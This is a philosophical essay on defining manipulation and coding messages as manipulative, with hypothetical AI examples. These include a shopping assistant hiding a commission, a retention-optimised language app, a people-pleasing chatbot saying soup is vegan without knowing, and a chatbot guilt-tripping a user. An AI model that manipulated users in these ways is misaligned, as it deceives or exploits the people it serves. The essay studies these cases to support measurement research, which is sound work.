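Dunstan suggests treating some peer pressure as temptation. For example, Sarah is trying to drink less, but her friend Percy keeps buying her drinks and calls her ungrateful when she refuses. She still believes that she shouldn't drink, but he has strengthened her desire to. By Noggle's standard for desires, this is faulty because what she most wants no longer matches what she thinks she has most reason to do.

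Noggle's 2025 book extends this idea to pressure in general. On his Mistake Account, a manipulator may induce either a faulty mental state, as before, or an akratic choice, which is a choice against one's own judgement of what is best. Pressure counts as manipulation because it works through akratic choices. Coders would add a question to their list: "Does the message push the target to do something that they still think they shouldn't?" The answer is yes if a user still believes that cancelling is right but gives up at the tenth "Are you sure?"

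Cohen disputes the claim that manipulative pressure works through akrasia, and two cases from *Interpersonal Manipulation* give a reason to doubt it. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat his food. Taylor hates drinking but joins in at his fraternity house because he needs the cheap room. Carola and Taylor may well have decided that giving in is now the best thing to do, and if so, neither acts against their own judgement. A defender of the Mistake Account could say that pressure heavy enough to make giving in sensible is coercion rather than manipulation. That is plausible for Mark's threat but less so for Taylor's situation, since he could find a more expensive room elsewhere.

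The subscriber may also have decided to pay £5 a month rather than spend ten more minutes in the conversation. A researcher could not tell this from the transcript, but in an experiment could ask participants, right after they give in, whether they still think cancelling would have been better.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* also describes a case of provocation. A politician makes sexist remarks to enrage the opposition, expecting their anger to put off undecided voters. The anger fits the remarks, so it isn't faulty, but the trickery account may still be able to count this as manipulation. Noggle discusses a dinner at which two rivals are courting the same person. One mentions a new finding in chemistry, knowing that the other, a chemist, will be boring about it at length. The chemist may be grateful for the news, but Noggle still calls this manipulation because the rival is drawing her attention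 away from what she thinks matters at that moment. Similarly, the politician may be trying to stop the opposition from thinking about the undecided voters. The answer to the third question would then be yes, although a coder would need to know the politician's plan to answer it.

### Influence that nobody intended

The fourth question has no obvious answer when an algorithm tests many notifications and keeps whichever ones bring people back. It may end up sending messages that make users feel guilty, even though nobody chose to use guilt. If manipulation requires an intention to lead someone astray, these messages would not count as manipulation.

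Dunstan loosens the requirement by way of a waiter. A customer asks whether the vegetable soup is vegan, and the waiter, who is busy and has no idea, says yes. The soup contains butter. This isn't a lie, because he neither knew nor cared whether it was true, and it fits what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Dunstan counts it as manipulation and revises the definition to cover it: people manipulate when they intentionally influence someone without intending to keep that person from falling short of the ideals. (This is close to the negligence that *Interpersonal Manipulation* requires.)

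The waiter is a good model for a chatbot trained to please users that answers "yes, it's vegan" with no information about the soup. But the revised definition is very broad. It would count the waiter as manipulating the customer even if the soup had contained no butter, and a coder would have to label true and harmless answers as manipulative whenever nobody had taken care to get them right. The definition also still requires influence to be intentional, so it does not apply to a system that has no intentions.

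The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the option of calling an algorithm manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent it from treating users manipulatively. A coder would need the company's records to judge this, for example to see whether anyone read the guilt-inducing notifications before the company sent them to everybody. Like the training objective, the designers' level of care would not help the coder sort individual messages.

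Researchers can also look at the direction of a system's errors. If the shop's chatbot gives 40 wrong breakdown figures by accident, some should be too high and some too low. If 36 are too high, chance is a poor explanation, because errors equally likely to go either way would favour the seller that heavily in fewer than one in ten million samples. The cause might still be innocent, since the model might have learned from web pages about breakdowns, many of which are written by people who sell warranties. To check, the researcher can run the same model with nothing to sell. If the errors are then about evenly split, the sales task is causing the bias, though this would not tell a coder which of the 36 messages to label.

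## Manipulation as hidden influence

Under the hidden-influence account, a coder checks whether the target is unaware of the influence and could not easily notice it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) requires both conditions. Someone who overlooks the word "sponsored" above a search result meets only the first, because they would see it if they looked more closely. The coder does not have to decide whether a belief is true or an emotion fits the situation.

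People can usually allow for the influences they know about. When they discover that someone has secretly steered them, Susser and colleagues argue, they realise that they did not understand their own motives, and they feel "played". A manipulator can steer people secretly by lying, or by playing on their desires or emotions without changing their beliefs, provided they do not notice. Secretly steering a friend towards a healthier diet also counts, because it harms the way the friend decides, whatever the outcome. Persuasion and coercion are both open, and even a person who gives in to a threat knows why they did so.

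The full definition adds that the influence is intentional and exploits weaknesses in how people decide. These weaknesses may be common to nearly everyone, like the tendency to follow the crowd, or particular to one person. Susser and colleagues give the example of a psychiatrist whose adverts appear only to people suspected of having depression, at the hours when they are thought to feel worst. They contrast this with a doctor's contact details on a health website, which are unlikely to influence anyone covertly. A coder could tell the two apart only by knowing how the advertiser chose the audience and the time.

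### Hidden influence and hidden intentions

The political theorist Alan Ware proposed an earlier version in 1981. According to Noggle, Ware's manipulator changes people's choices, values or reasons by restricting or structuring their options, for example by withholding information. The target does not know or understand how this affects the choice, and anyone in the manipulator's position would normally be morally responsible for the results. A customer who knows that a salesperson is trying to influence them, but not how, can therefore still be manipulated.

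Other philosophers hold that the manipulator must hide the intention rather than the influence. Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation always involves deception about what the manipulator intends. This fits a con artist who befriends a widow, since she notices every kindness and is mistaken only about its purpose. Whitfield (2020), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, also focuses on intentions. Whitfield's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, requires methods that "obscure and render deniable" what the manipulator is trying to do.

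Noggle asks to whom the intention must be deniable, and how plausibly. Coders need an answer, because a user who sees only the chat may find an innocent explanation plausible when a coder who has read the system's instructions does not. Noggle also doubts that manipulation requires hidden intentions. In 1964 a television advert showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and suggested that the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Many people call the advert manipulative, even though it was obviously meant to turn voters against Goldwater.

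### Four things that can be hidden

Klenk points out that the account is of little use for generative AI until someone specifies what has to be hidden, which could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the message was produced. A coder also needs to consider whether the target can tell that someone is trying to influence them.

Suppose a user asks a shopping assistant which vacuum cleaner to buy for a flat with a dog. It replies, "I'd get the cordless one. It picks up pet hair well, and most dog owners choose it." Both claims are true. The company that operates the assistant earns £30 on each sale of that model, and the reply does not mention this. A line at the top of the screen identifies the assistant as an AI.

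The four rules in the table all begin, "Label the message manipulative if the target does not know, and could not easily find out, …"

| What is hidden | How the rule continues | Label for the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt | "that someone is trying to influence them" | Not manipulative |
| The aim | "what the influencer is trying to achieve" | Manipulative |
| The psychological mechanism | "how the message works on their thoughts or feelings" | Disputable |
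| The source | "who or what is behind the message" | Depends on whether the operator counts as a source |

The attempt is open because the user asked for advice and received it. If the user had asked how to get dog hair out of a carpet and the assistant had worked the cordless model into its cleaning tips, the attempt could have been hidden. Susser and colleagues have a similar worry about adverts designed to look like ordinary users' posts.

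Under the hidden-aim rule, the coding depends on the commission, because the user can tell that the assistant favours the cordless model but not that the operator profits from the sale. The rule must therefore explicitly cover such further aims. Otherwise, a coder could answer that the aim was to get the user to buy a vacuum cleaner, which is not hidden.

It also needs a limit, since people constantly keep their purposes private. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, notes that customers do not manipulate a seller merely by not saying why they want the product. He cites Thomas Carson's view that withholding information can be deceptive if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. A coding rule could borrow this test. An app that presents itself as an independent adviser would have to mention the commission,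 but a shop's own assistant might not have to explain that the shop makes money from sales.

The hidden-mechanism rule gives the same label whether or not there is a commission. The words "most dog owners choose it" may work by making the user want to follow the crowd, and the user may not notice this. Cohen describes a company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers come to believe, wrongly, that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. The company has told no lies and everyone can see the colour, but few customers will realise that the colour is affecting their judgement.

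Taken literally, however, this rule would apply to most messages, because people seldom know how words influence them. Klenk notes that many everyday decisions come from processes outside awareness, and that these often seem legitimate. A researcher could restrict the rule to wording that the influencer chose to exploit a weakness. The coder would then need to find evidence of why the assistant mentioned other dog owners, and decide whether following their example is a weakness or a sensible shortcut.

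The line at the top of the screen reveals the source if "source" means whoever is speaking, but the source remains hidden if it includes anyone with a financial stake in the message. Whitfield describes a clear case of disguise, in which a lobbying organisation prints marketing material to look like utility bills. Failing to mention that a message comes from an AI is a less obvious case. As Klenk observes, a rule that treats this omission as enough would make every undeclared AI message manipulative. An app's manipulation rate could then fall from 100 percent to zero when its operator added one line to the screen, and coders would give the vacuum cleaner recommendation and a weather forecast the same code both before and after the change.

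All four rules also need a threshold for "could not easily find out". A researcher can test this by asking the assistant, in the same conversation, "Does anyone earn money if I buy this?" If it answers truthfully, a user who wondered about its motives could have learned of the commission with one question. If it falsely says no, the second condition is met. A disclosure on page 14 of the terms of service is harder to classify, because users can find it but hardly any will.

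### Cookies and subscriptions

Klenk offers two counterexamples in which the target is aware of the influence. An estate agent fills a house with the smell of freshly baked cookies, and buyers like the house more even though they know why the agent baked them. A company makes a subscription so tiresome to cancel that customers give up, even though they know what is stopping them. Klenk counts both as manipulation, and a coder who requires hidden influence would miss them.

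Susser and colleagues' answer suits the cookies example better than the subscription one. They suspect that in most cases of apparently open manipulation, the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed. An estate agent would be unlikely to put up a sign explaining the smell, so a defender can say that the agent tried to manipulate the buyers but failed with those who saw through it. But if the agent did put up a sign and the buyers still liked the house more, the defender would have to say that there was no manipulation.

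The subscription company does not need to hide anything, because the obstacle works even on people who see it. Susser and colleagues accept that some "dark patterns" (designs that steer users against their own interests) inconvenience people openly and so are not manipulation. A study that used their account would need a separate label for obstruction, or it would miss a practice that many people object to. A defender of the account could add that the company may have concealed the difficulty when the customer signed up, in which case the coder should label the sign-up page manipulative, not the cancellation page.

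Bělohrad has a different reply to cases of open influence, which is to class influence that people can see but cannot resist as coercion. Cohen answers with the attractive sales representatives whom drug companies send to doctors. The doctors know why the representatives are so attentive, but the visits still affect what they prescribe. It would be absurd to call this coercion. Cohen adds that knowing about an influence normally gives people more control over what they do, so if open charm coerced the doctors, secret charm would presumably coerce them even more.

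The example of the doctors also weakens what Klenk, in an earlier paper, considers the account's main theoretical attraction. Requiring manipulation to be hidden avoids having to explain how visible influence could be manipulative. If people see an influence and willingly go along with it, it is hard to say what is wrong, and if they go along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. But the doctors see the companies' influence and could resist it, and many people would still say that the companies manipulate them.

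### Who has to notice

Klenk also objects in that paper that the account makes manipulation depend on the victim. Suppose a car salesperson tries to sell a customer a more expensive model by appealing to pride in what colleagues will think. If the customer sees through this, even by luck, the account implies that no manipulation took place, although the same behaviour would have counted as manipulation with a less alert customer. Klenk worries that victims who could have uncovered the influence will then seem partly at fault. Governments may also prefer teaching the public to spot manipulation to restricting the companies that practise it, because teaching is politically easier.

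A defender can avoid the first difficulty by counting attempts to hide an influence, whether or not they succeed. Klenk considers this reply and says that Susser and colleagues reject it, but their position is closer to it than he suggests. They call attempted covertness "central to manipulation" and require an unaware target only for successful manipulation. Coders can therefore label messages by the attempt, so the sales pitch gets the same label whoever hears it.

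The definition also does not settle who should prevent manipulation. Theft means taking something without the owner's consent, but that does not make owners responsible for stopping thieves. Susser and colleagues call for limits on the data companies collect about people, and doubt that standard privacy notices can protect users.

Measurement still faces a version of this problem, because what people could easily notice depends on what they already know. If most users learn that shopping assistants earn commissions, coders who imagine a typical user may stop labelling the vacuum cleaner recommendation manipulative. The manipulation rate would then fall even if the messages stayed the same. It could also rise because, as Susser and colleagues note, people pay less attention to an interface as they get used to it. A researcher comparing two years should therefore give coders the same description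 of what the user knows for both years.

### What a coder can check

Klenk concedes that the hidden-influence criterion seems easy to apply, and in one respect it is. A coder with the transcript and the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) can often see whether the operator had a stake in the sale and whether the assistant disclosed it. Two coders are far more likely to agree on this than on how much fear a burst hose warrants.

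Whether an interest was disclosed is only a substitute for whether the target noticed it. Occasionally a user writes "I suppose you get a cut?", but most leave no evidence of what they noticed. Researchers who give a model a hidden incentive in an experiment can ask participants what they suspected. Those who have only transcripts and system prompts would do better to report a rate of undisclosed interests than to imply they know what users failed to see.

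A coder who can read the system prompt may still miss a hidden interest, because an operator could train an assistant to prefer certain products without mentioning commissions in its instructions. The coder could also make the opposite error and count a secret commission as hidden influence when it did not affect the advice. This would be the case if the assistant recommended the cordless model just as often when its instructions did not mention the commission.

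### When disclosure removes the label

Suppose the assistant adds, "We earn £30 if you buy this one." Under the hidden-aim rule, the recommendation is no longer manipulative. But if 30 in every 100 users buy the vacuum cleaner both before and after the change, the recommendation's influence is just as strong. An operator could therefore, with no loss of sales, bring its manipulation rate down to zero by disclosing its commissions.

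Openness does not always weaken an influence. Cohen notes that advertising works even when it is clearly labelled, and that placebo pills can help patients even when their doctors tell them the pills are placebos. Experiments have tested the same question by telling people about a default. In Klenk's example, an online marketing expert sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

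Susser and colleagues say that once people know about an influence, it becomes a regular part of how they decide. Even so, their decision may not change. They also say that notifying people is not enough to neutralise manipulation, because people need to understand who is influencing them, how and why. A stricter rule could therefore keep the manipulation label until the assistant also explained that it had mentioned other dog owners because people tend to follow the crowd. If users still bought the vacuum cleaner, a defender could say that they had decided knowingly, and that the strength of the influence is a matter of efficacy, not manipulation. This is plausible for a vacuum cleaner, but less so for the marketing expert, who understands the influence and still cannot resist it.

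In Alan Strudler's version of the account, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an influence is manipulative if it works "only because the person is unaware" of how it came about, so the effect of disclosure becomes part of the test. If disclosing the commission cuts purchases from 30 in 100 to 10, about 20 of the original sales appear to have depended on ignorance. If purchases stay at 30, there is no sign that ignorance mattered, and the original message does not meet Strudler's condition even though it kept the commission secret. It could still be manipulative, since he does not claim that his condition covers every case. The unchanged total could also mislead, because the disclosure might put off some buyers while winning over others with its honesty.

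## Manipulation as disrespect for the other person's agency

The doctors who enjoy visits from attractive sales representatives know what the visits are for, so it is hard to call the influence hidden. The respect account explains why the visits can still seem manipulative. The drug company has found something that makes doctors prescribe, and it uses that on them instead of trying to show them that its pills are better.

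### Reasons as levers

Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that manipulators see reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason can serve them as well as a good one, or better. Suppose someone wants a colleague to come to a dull leaving party and says, "The boss will be there." This is true, and it may be a good reason to go. But the speaker would have mentioned free food instead, or lied, if that had been more likely to work.

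The objection to treating people like this goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may use another person merely as a means. According to Thomas Hill, Kant's discussion of respect includes the idea that people should try to reason with others instead of manipulating them "by nonrational techniques". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against following Kant too closely, because his idea of a rational agent seems very intellectual. If respect means treating everyone as that kind of reasoner, a daughter wrongs her father when she tearfully pleads with him to stop smoking. Dowding and Oprea, who write about manipulation in politics and public policy, similarly complain that many philosophical accounts overlook how far real people fall short of the rational ideal.

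In Massimo Renzo's 2025 version, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. The manipulator relies on the target reasoning well enough to be useful, and the target's agency is "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself". For example, a fake invoice works best on a conscientious accountant, who checks that the supplier exists, sees that the payment is overdue and sends the money, as the fraudster intended.

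### Explaining a wrong and defining a label

Much of this literature explains why manipulation is wrong without defining it. Renzo does both, but Mills's remark about levers and Hill's about Kant mainly concern why manipulation is wrong. A researcher can't take a coding rule directly from such an explanation, because it may apply equally well to other wrongs.

Sunstein (2025) writes in *Evaluating Manipulation* that, on Kantian grounds, manipulation, lies and paternalistic coercion are wrong for similar reasons, since they deprive people of agency, insult their dignity and fail to respect their autonomy. If the same reasons apply to all three, a coder cannot use them to tell the three apart. A coder told to "label the message manipulative if it disrespects the target's agency" would also apply the label to threats, insults and a chatbot's reply of "You wouldn't understand" to a question about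 mortgages.

*Defining Manipulation* (2025) defines manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This definition excludes the remark about mortgages if the chatbot isn't trying to influence anyone. But a coder still has to know which ways of influencing people respect that capacity, and can't work that out from the word "respect" alone.

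Marcia Baron's work shows the same difficulty. In 2003 she described manipulativeness as an Aristotelian vice of excess. On her account, manipulative people go wrong in how much they try to influence others, and in whom they try to influence, how, when and for what ends. People with the opposite vice hold back when they should speak up, for example by letting a drunken guest drive home. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this probably can't identify manipulation, because coercion is also an excess of influence but isn't manipulation. The same is true of pressing sound arguments on someone who has every right to decide alone and has asked not to hear them.

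A vice is also a trait that people show over many occasions, so coders could not find it in a single message. The concept is better suited to judging a whole system, and it gives a reason not to rely on the manipulation rate alone. A chatbot that answers "That's up to you" when a user plans to drive home after six beers does not raise the rate, but Baron would hardly call it virtuous. Developers who cared only about reducing the rate might produce more answers like that.

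Baron's later account is closer to something a coder could use. She argues that manipulation requires only the aim of getting people to do what one wants and recklessness about the means. The manipulator need not be aware of this aim.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk has turned this thought into a definition, the indifference view, which is the easiest version of the respect account to code. In the paper that criticised the hidden-influence account, he sets two conditions. First, the influencer wants the target to do, think or feel something and uses some method to bring it about. Second, the influencer disregards whether that method reveals to the target any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it. Klenk first called such influence "careless", but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) that he changed the word because it made readers picture lazy people. Manipulators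 often plan with great care and are indifferent only to whether their method shows the target any reasons.

The same article uses fraud to contrast this view with the trickery account. Few fraudsters deceive for the sake of deceiving. They want money and use whatever gets it, so on Klenk's view an intention to mislead is not what makes them manipulators.

In another paper, *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk says that a method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to respond to their reasons because they recognise them. A picture or a display of emotion can do this. The daughter's tears may help her father recognise what his death would mean to her, which is a reason for him to stop smoking. Klenk's view therefore avoids the Kantian version's risk of cold intellectualism. It doesn't settle the dispute about whose standards count, since the influencer and the coder may disagree about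 what is a reason.

Klenk's account allows influencers to be selfish. It requires only that they choose a method that helps people see their reasons. Someone who puts up a poster about the real benefits of a new medicine need not care about the aims of everyone who walks past.

This separates the indifference view from an account that looks at whether the outcome is reasonable for the target. Suppose an assistant satisfies the tracking rule because it stops recommending a savings account when the terms get worse. When the terms are good, though, it gets people to sign up by writing, "Your sister sorted hers out years ago." It makes sure the user has a reason to open the account, but then uses sibling rivalry to persuade them. According to Klenk, people who care about the outcome but not the process seem manipulative, while those who care only about the process do not.

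### What a system is for

The trickery account had trouble with notifications that an algorithm keeps because they bring users back, since nobody meant them to mislead. The indifference view can handle them because Klenk defines an influence's aim by its function, the effect that explains why it is there. The aim of such a notification is to bring people back, even if its text came from a random word generator.

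Klenk applies this to websites that make subscriptions hard to cancel. The function of the design is to lock customers in, whether or not any one designer wanted that. He thinks a company's intentions are a poor guide to a particular influence, even when they are on record. He quotes Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, on the company's early aim of consuming as much of people's time and attention as possible. That aim is only weakly linked to what a particular user saw, but the function of the page is easier to establish.

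With a language model, the researcher has to ask what its developers optimised it for. The answer is fairly clear if they rewarded the model for each sale, but less clear if they rewarded replies that users rated highly, because people may rate a reply highly because it helped them see something or because it flattered them. The developers may not know which of these the model learned to do.

### A rule in three questions

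A researcher could give coders these questions:

1. Aim: Is the message there to get the target to do, believe or feel something in particular?
2. Means: Does the message take the form it does because that helps the target see reasons for doing, believing or feeling it?
3. Room to refuse: If the target says no, does the influencer accept the answer?

Following Klenk's definition, the coder labels the message manipulative if the answer about aim is yes and the answer about means is no. The question about refusal comes from the broader idea of respect, which holds that people should be free to decide both whether and how to pursue a goal.

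Coders should record the answer about refusal in a separate column, and it should not affect the label. A person who keeps offering sound arguments after being asked to stop leaves little room to refuse but isn't manipulating anyone. A fraudster, by contrast, might text a parent, "Mum, I've lost my phone, can you send £600?" and give up at the first sign of doubt. The parent could easily refuse, but the text is still manipulative.

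Coders need a note on the word "because" in the question about means, since influencers often have more than one motive. A shop might allow its chatbot to send only messages that help customers compare products, and then pick whichever of those sells the most. *Interpersonal Manipulation* suggests asking whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. The shop would have, so its messages are not manipulative, even though it also wants sales. Gorin's politician gives good arguments for protecting the environment only because they win votes, and would have used bad ones if those had won more, so the arguments count as manipulative.

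Coders do not need to know whether the message worked, because Klenk defines what it is to act manipulatively and says that being manipulated needs a separate theory.

### One text, two labels

Two language-learning apps each have an assistant that talks to people who want to cancel. A learner studying Portuguese for a trip to Lisbon writes that she is thinking of giving up. Both assistants reply, "You've finished 60 of the 80 lessons. It would be a shame to stop now." The figures are correct. A coder who has only the two transcripts must give both replies the same label, even though the evidence behind the replies differs.

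| What the coder can look at | First app | Second app |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "Help learners decide whether the course still suits them" | "Keep learners subscribed" |
| Training objective | Learners' later reports of whether the advice helped them decide | The share of learners who stayed |
| Reasoning before the reply | "She may not realise how close she is to the end" | "People this far in hate to lose their progress" |
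| Label | Not manipulative | Manipulative |

In practice, the three kinds of evidence will rarely agree so clearly, and coders will often have only one of them. An app's instructions may be harmless while its training objective rewards renewals. When coders have only the transcript, the researcher should let them answer "cannot tell" to the question about means, and should report how often they do. Otherwise coders will guess from the tone, and they may give a warm reply from the first app a worse label than a dry one from the second.

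Klenk suggests comparing a message with what the system would have written to reveal reasons. This does not help with this learner, because an assistant designed only to inform her might have written the same sentence. The researcher has to change the learner's situation. Suppose the learner adds that the trip is off and that she has no other use for Portuguese. Her progress is now a much weaker reason to continue, and an assistant designed to inform her should stop mentioning it. If the system still says that it would be a shame to stop, its use of the sentence does not depend on whether she has a reason to stay.

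This method also keeps coders from labelling everything the second app writes as manipulative because of its training objective, which is the danger Klenk sees for generative AI in general. If the learner asks which lesson covers the past tense and the assistant answers "Lesson 12", the coder has no ground for labelling the answer manipulative, because an assistant built to inform would give the same answer to her and everyone else who asked.

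But some influencers would pass every such comparison. *Interpersonal Manipulation* imagines trying to influence *Star Trek*'s logical Mr Spock when written proofs are the only means available. Every proof would reveal reasons to him, yet the influencer could still be using the proofs only for their effect on him. If an app's customers were all like Spock, a coder could find its indifference only by examining its objective or its reasoning, and might reasonably question whether looking for it was worthwhile.

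### Manipulating people for their own good

Renzo says that manipulators use people to serve the manipulator's ends, which seems to leave out well-meaning manipulators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this with the case of a woman who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away, which appears to serve the woman's own ends. Renzo replies that the friend has adopted her happiness as an end but is not treating her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it, and so is still imposing an end on her.

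Suppose a woman who has left her partner tells a support chatbot that she might go back to him. It could answer, "After everything your sister did to get you out?" or "You wrote down why you left. Would you like to read it again?" Both replies may upset her, and both are meant to keep her away from him. The coder labels the first manipulative if the chatbot used guilt because guilt works, even if the guilt trip was justified. The second is not manipulative, because the chatbot chose it to remind her of her own reasons.

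A rule about undermining autonomy would be harder to apply to the guilt trip, because the guilt trip supports a decision that she made autonomously. A defender of such a rule can say that the guilt trip reduces her autonomy for a moment but protects it in the long run. Coders would then have to weigh the brief loss against the long-term protection. Under the indifference rule, they would only have to determine why the chatbot chose guilt.

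Paternalism can be disrespectful without being manipulative. Cholbi argues in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* that paternalists wrong people by substituting their own judgement for those people's about which ends to pursue, or how to pursue them. They can do this openly. A chatbot that refuses to explain a legal but risky diet, and says this is for the user's own good, is paternalistic, but it doesn't tamper with the user's thinking or feelings.

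Parents are a harder case because they often use whatever method gets small children into their coats. Klenk accepts that this is manipulation but says it may well be permissible, because young children do not yet grasp many reasons, and that it becomes less acceptable as they grow up. A coder labelling a homework app should therefore apply the same rule to pupils of six and sixteen, and leave others to decide how much the label matters at each age.

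### Courtship

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate people has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy. Manipulators usually let their targets make their own choices, and depend on them doing so. An autonomous person also would not rationally reject all manipulation, because much of it is benign and some is valuable. Buss's best-known example is romantic love, which people often cultivate, and perhaps have to cultivate, through manipulation.

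Someone who waits a day before answering a text, so as not to seem too keen, meets both of Klenk's conditions. They wait to make the other person keener, not to show them any reason to be. A coder applying these conditions would label the delay manipulative. If chatbots flirt, joke or cheer people up in similar ways, the measured rate of manipulation will include a lot of behavior that nobody minds.

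Klenk replies by keeping the label "manipulation" without the disapproval. Klenk holds that lovers may manipulate each other legitimately, with nothing to regret, and that whether manipulation is wrong depends on whether the setting calls for persuasion instead. Cohen, who thinks manipulation is a cluster of features with no sharp boundary, also denies that it is typically bad. This reply is consistent, but it creates a problem for anyone who publishes a manipulation rate, since most readers will take the word as a criticism.

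Other defenders of the respect account can answer Buss more directly. Autonomy, they can say, involves more than having a choice, and false information or heavy pressure reduces it even when the choice remains. They can also deny that the manipulation people would welcome in courtship is wrongful. Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship supports this second reply, since people who date expect some performance from each other. Similarly, someone who pays for a flirtatious companion app has presumably agreed to the flirtation, but not to its use in getting them to renew the subscription.

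A researcher could therefore ask coders to record what the user had signed up for. Coders could also use the question about refusal to distinguish a flirt who accepts "no" from one who does not. To distinguish a flirt who accepts "no" from a fraudster who gives up easily, they would need to know whether the message was false.

### Whether manipulation is a wrong of its own

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Gibert (2023) argues that the wrong of manipulation is "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights". By contrast, she says, most philosophers think they can explain why manipulation is wrong without mentioning any other wrong. The fraudster who texts the parent is trying to take someone else's money, which would be enough for Gibert to condemn the text.

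To defend this, Gibert has to find an infringed right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, with independent reason to believe in each right. The second language app is a difficult case for her. It told the learner the truth, used no private information and would have let the learner cancel. If the app wronged the learner, it is hard to name the right it infringed, unless people have a right not to be influenced in this way. That right seems to restate the respect account. But Gibert could say that the app did nothing wrong, and many people would agree, since it only mentioned 60 finished lessons.

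If Gibert is right, a researcher can no longer defend a coding rule by saying that it picks out a special kind of disrespect. Her argument doesn't affect Klenk's rule, which makes no claim about wrongness, but the labels it produces would not alone show that anything bad had happened. Gibert also doubts that anyone needs a definition of manipulation to settle the moral questions about it. A researcher who wants to count manipulative messages does need one, but could partly accommodate her view by asking coders to record any right that each labelled message infringed. If coders recorded no infringed right for most of these messages, readers who share her view would have little reason to be alarmed by the rate of manipulation.

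## Accurate appeals to fear

A fear appeal is an attempt to change behaviour by arousing fear of a danger. It can be honest and do the reader good. Suppose a 45-year-old who smokes a pack a day asks a health assistant whether there is any point in quitting now. The assistant replies, "I'd like to persuade you to stop, so I'm going to describe emphysema." It writes that people with advanced emphysema can be too breathless to dress without a rest, that some need oxygen day and night, and that the damaged lung tissue does not grow back. It adds that about one in four smokers like this user will develop the disease, and that quitting now would lower the chance. Suppose that all of this is right.

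### One message in four versions

In the open version, doctors chose this description because it helps smokers understand what the disease is like. In the tested version, the assistant's developers tried 50 messages and kept this one only because more users signed up for help with quitting after reading it. They would have kept a misleading message if it had led more users to sign up. In the sponsored version, doctors again chose the words, but a maker of nicotine patches secretly pays for the assistant. In the exaggerated version, the assistant writes "nearly every smoker gets this", although its briefing gives the correct figure.

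| Coding rule | Open | Tested | Sponsored | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing account, loose rule | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Bypassing account, damage rule | Depends on what the fear does | Depends on what the fear does | Depends on what the fear does | Depends on what the fear does |
| Trickery account | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Only if the omission misleads | Manipulative |
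| Hidden-influence account, hidden-aim rule | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Disputable |
| Respect account, indifference rule | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Manipulative |

The details about dressing and oxygen are meant partly to frighten, not just to give reasons, so the loose rule applies to all four versions. Under the damage rule, the label depends on whether fear makes the user deliberate worse. Users of the open, tested and sponsored versions read the same words, so those three must get the same label. The false figure in the fourth version doesn't determine its label, because a user can reason well from a false premise, as Jones's voters did.

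On the trickery account, the open version is not manipulative as long as the fear is proportionate to the danger. Neither is the tested version, since its developers were not trying to mislead anyone. Dunstan's revised definition would count the tested version as manipulative because the developers took no care to avoid misleading people. The sponsor's identity doesn't affect whether smoking destroys lungs, but it would matter if the assistant then recommended patches over something cheaper. The exaggerated version is manipulative because it is clearly meant to create a false belief.

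Under the hidden-aim rule, the open and tested versions pass because the assistant announces what it is trying to do. Users don't know about the 50 trial messages, but the developers used those to choose the wording, which is separate from the aim. The patch maker's aim is hidden, so that version fails. In the exaggerated version the aim is open, but Susser and colleagues count lying as a way of steering people secretly. However, a user could look up the real figure in a minute, so the influence may be too easy to notice to count as hidden.

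Under the indifference rule, the label depends on why the words were chosen. The doctors wanted smokers to see what they have reason to avoid, and the patch maker's money does not affect the label as long as the company does not change the wording. The developers of the tested version did not care whether the message showed anyone a reason. Whoever wrote the exaggerated version could have shown the user the real danger by giving the real figure. This rule could count against ordinary health campaigns. A campaign that chooses its posters purely by how many people quit would get the same label as the tested version, while one that also checks what people understood might not.

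### Warnings that add no information

*Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) criticises the usual practice in bioethics of counting every influence between rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation. The now-standard counterexample to loose bypassing rules, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws on that article, is a graphic portrayal of the dangers of smoking, or of texting while driving, that tells people nothing new.

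A smoker who already knows that cigarettes cause lung disease gets no new reason to quit from a picture of a diseased lung. If the picture still makes quitting more likely, it must do so by some means other than giving a new reason. A coder following the loose rule would then label the picture "manipulative", even though it doesn't obviously manipulate anybody.

Some judges have taken a view closer to the loose rule. A US appeals court blocked graphic warnings on cigarette packs partly because it saw them as "unabashed attempts to evoke emotion" and to "browbeat consumers into quitting". *Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers* (Evans, Peters and colleagues, 2015) quotes the ruling and argues against it.

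A defender of the loose rule can argue that the pictures add information. Evans and colleagues point out that a photograph of advanced mouth cancer, with diseased teeth and gums, contains more detail than the words "cigarettes cause cancer". This argument is plausible the first time a smoker sees the photograph. But Evans and colleagues also calculate that a pack-a-day smoker could see such warnings 600 times a month, and by the end of the month the smoker can have little left to learn from them.

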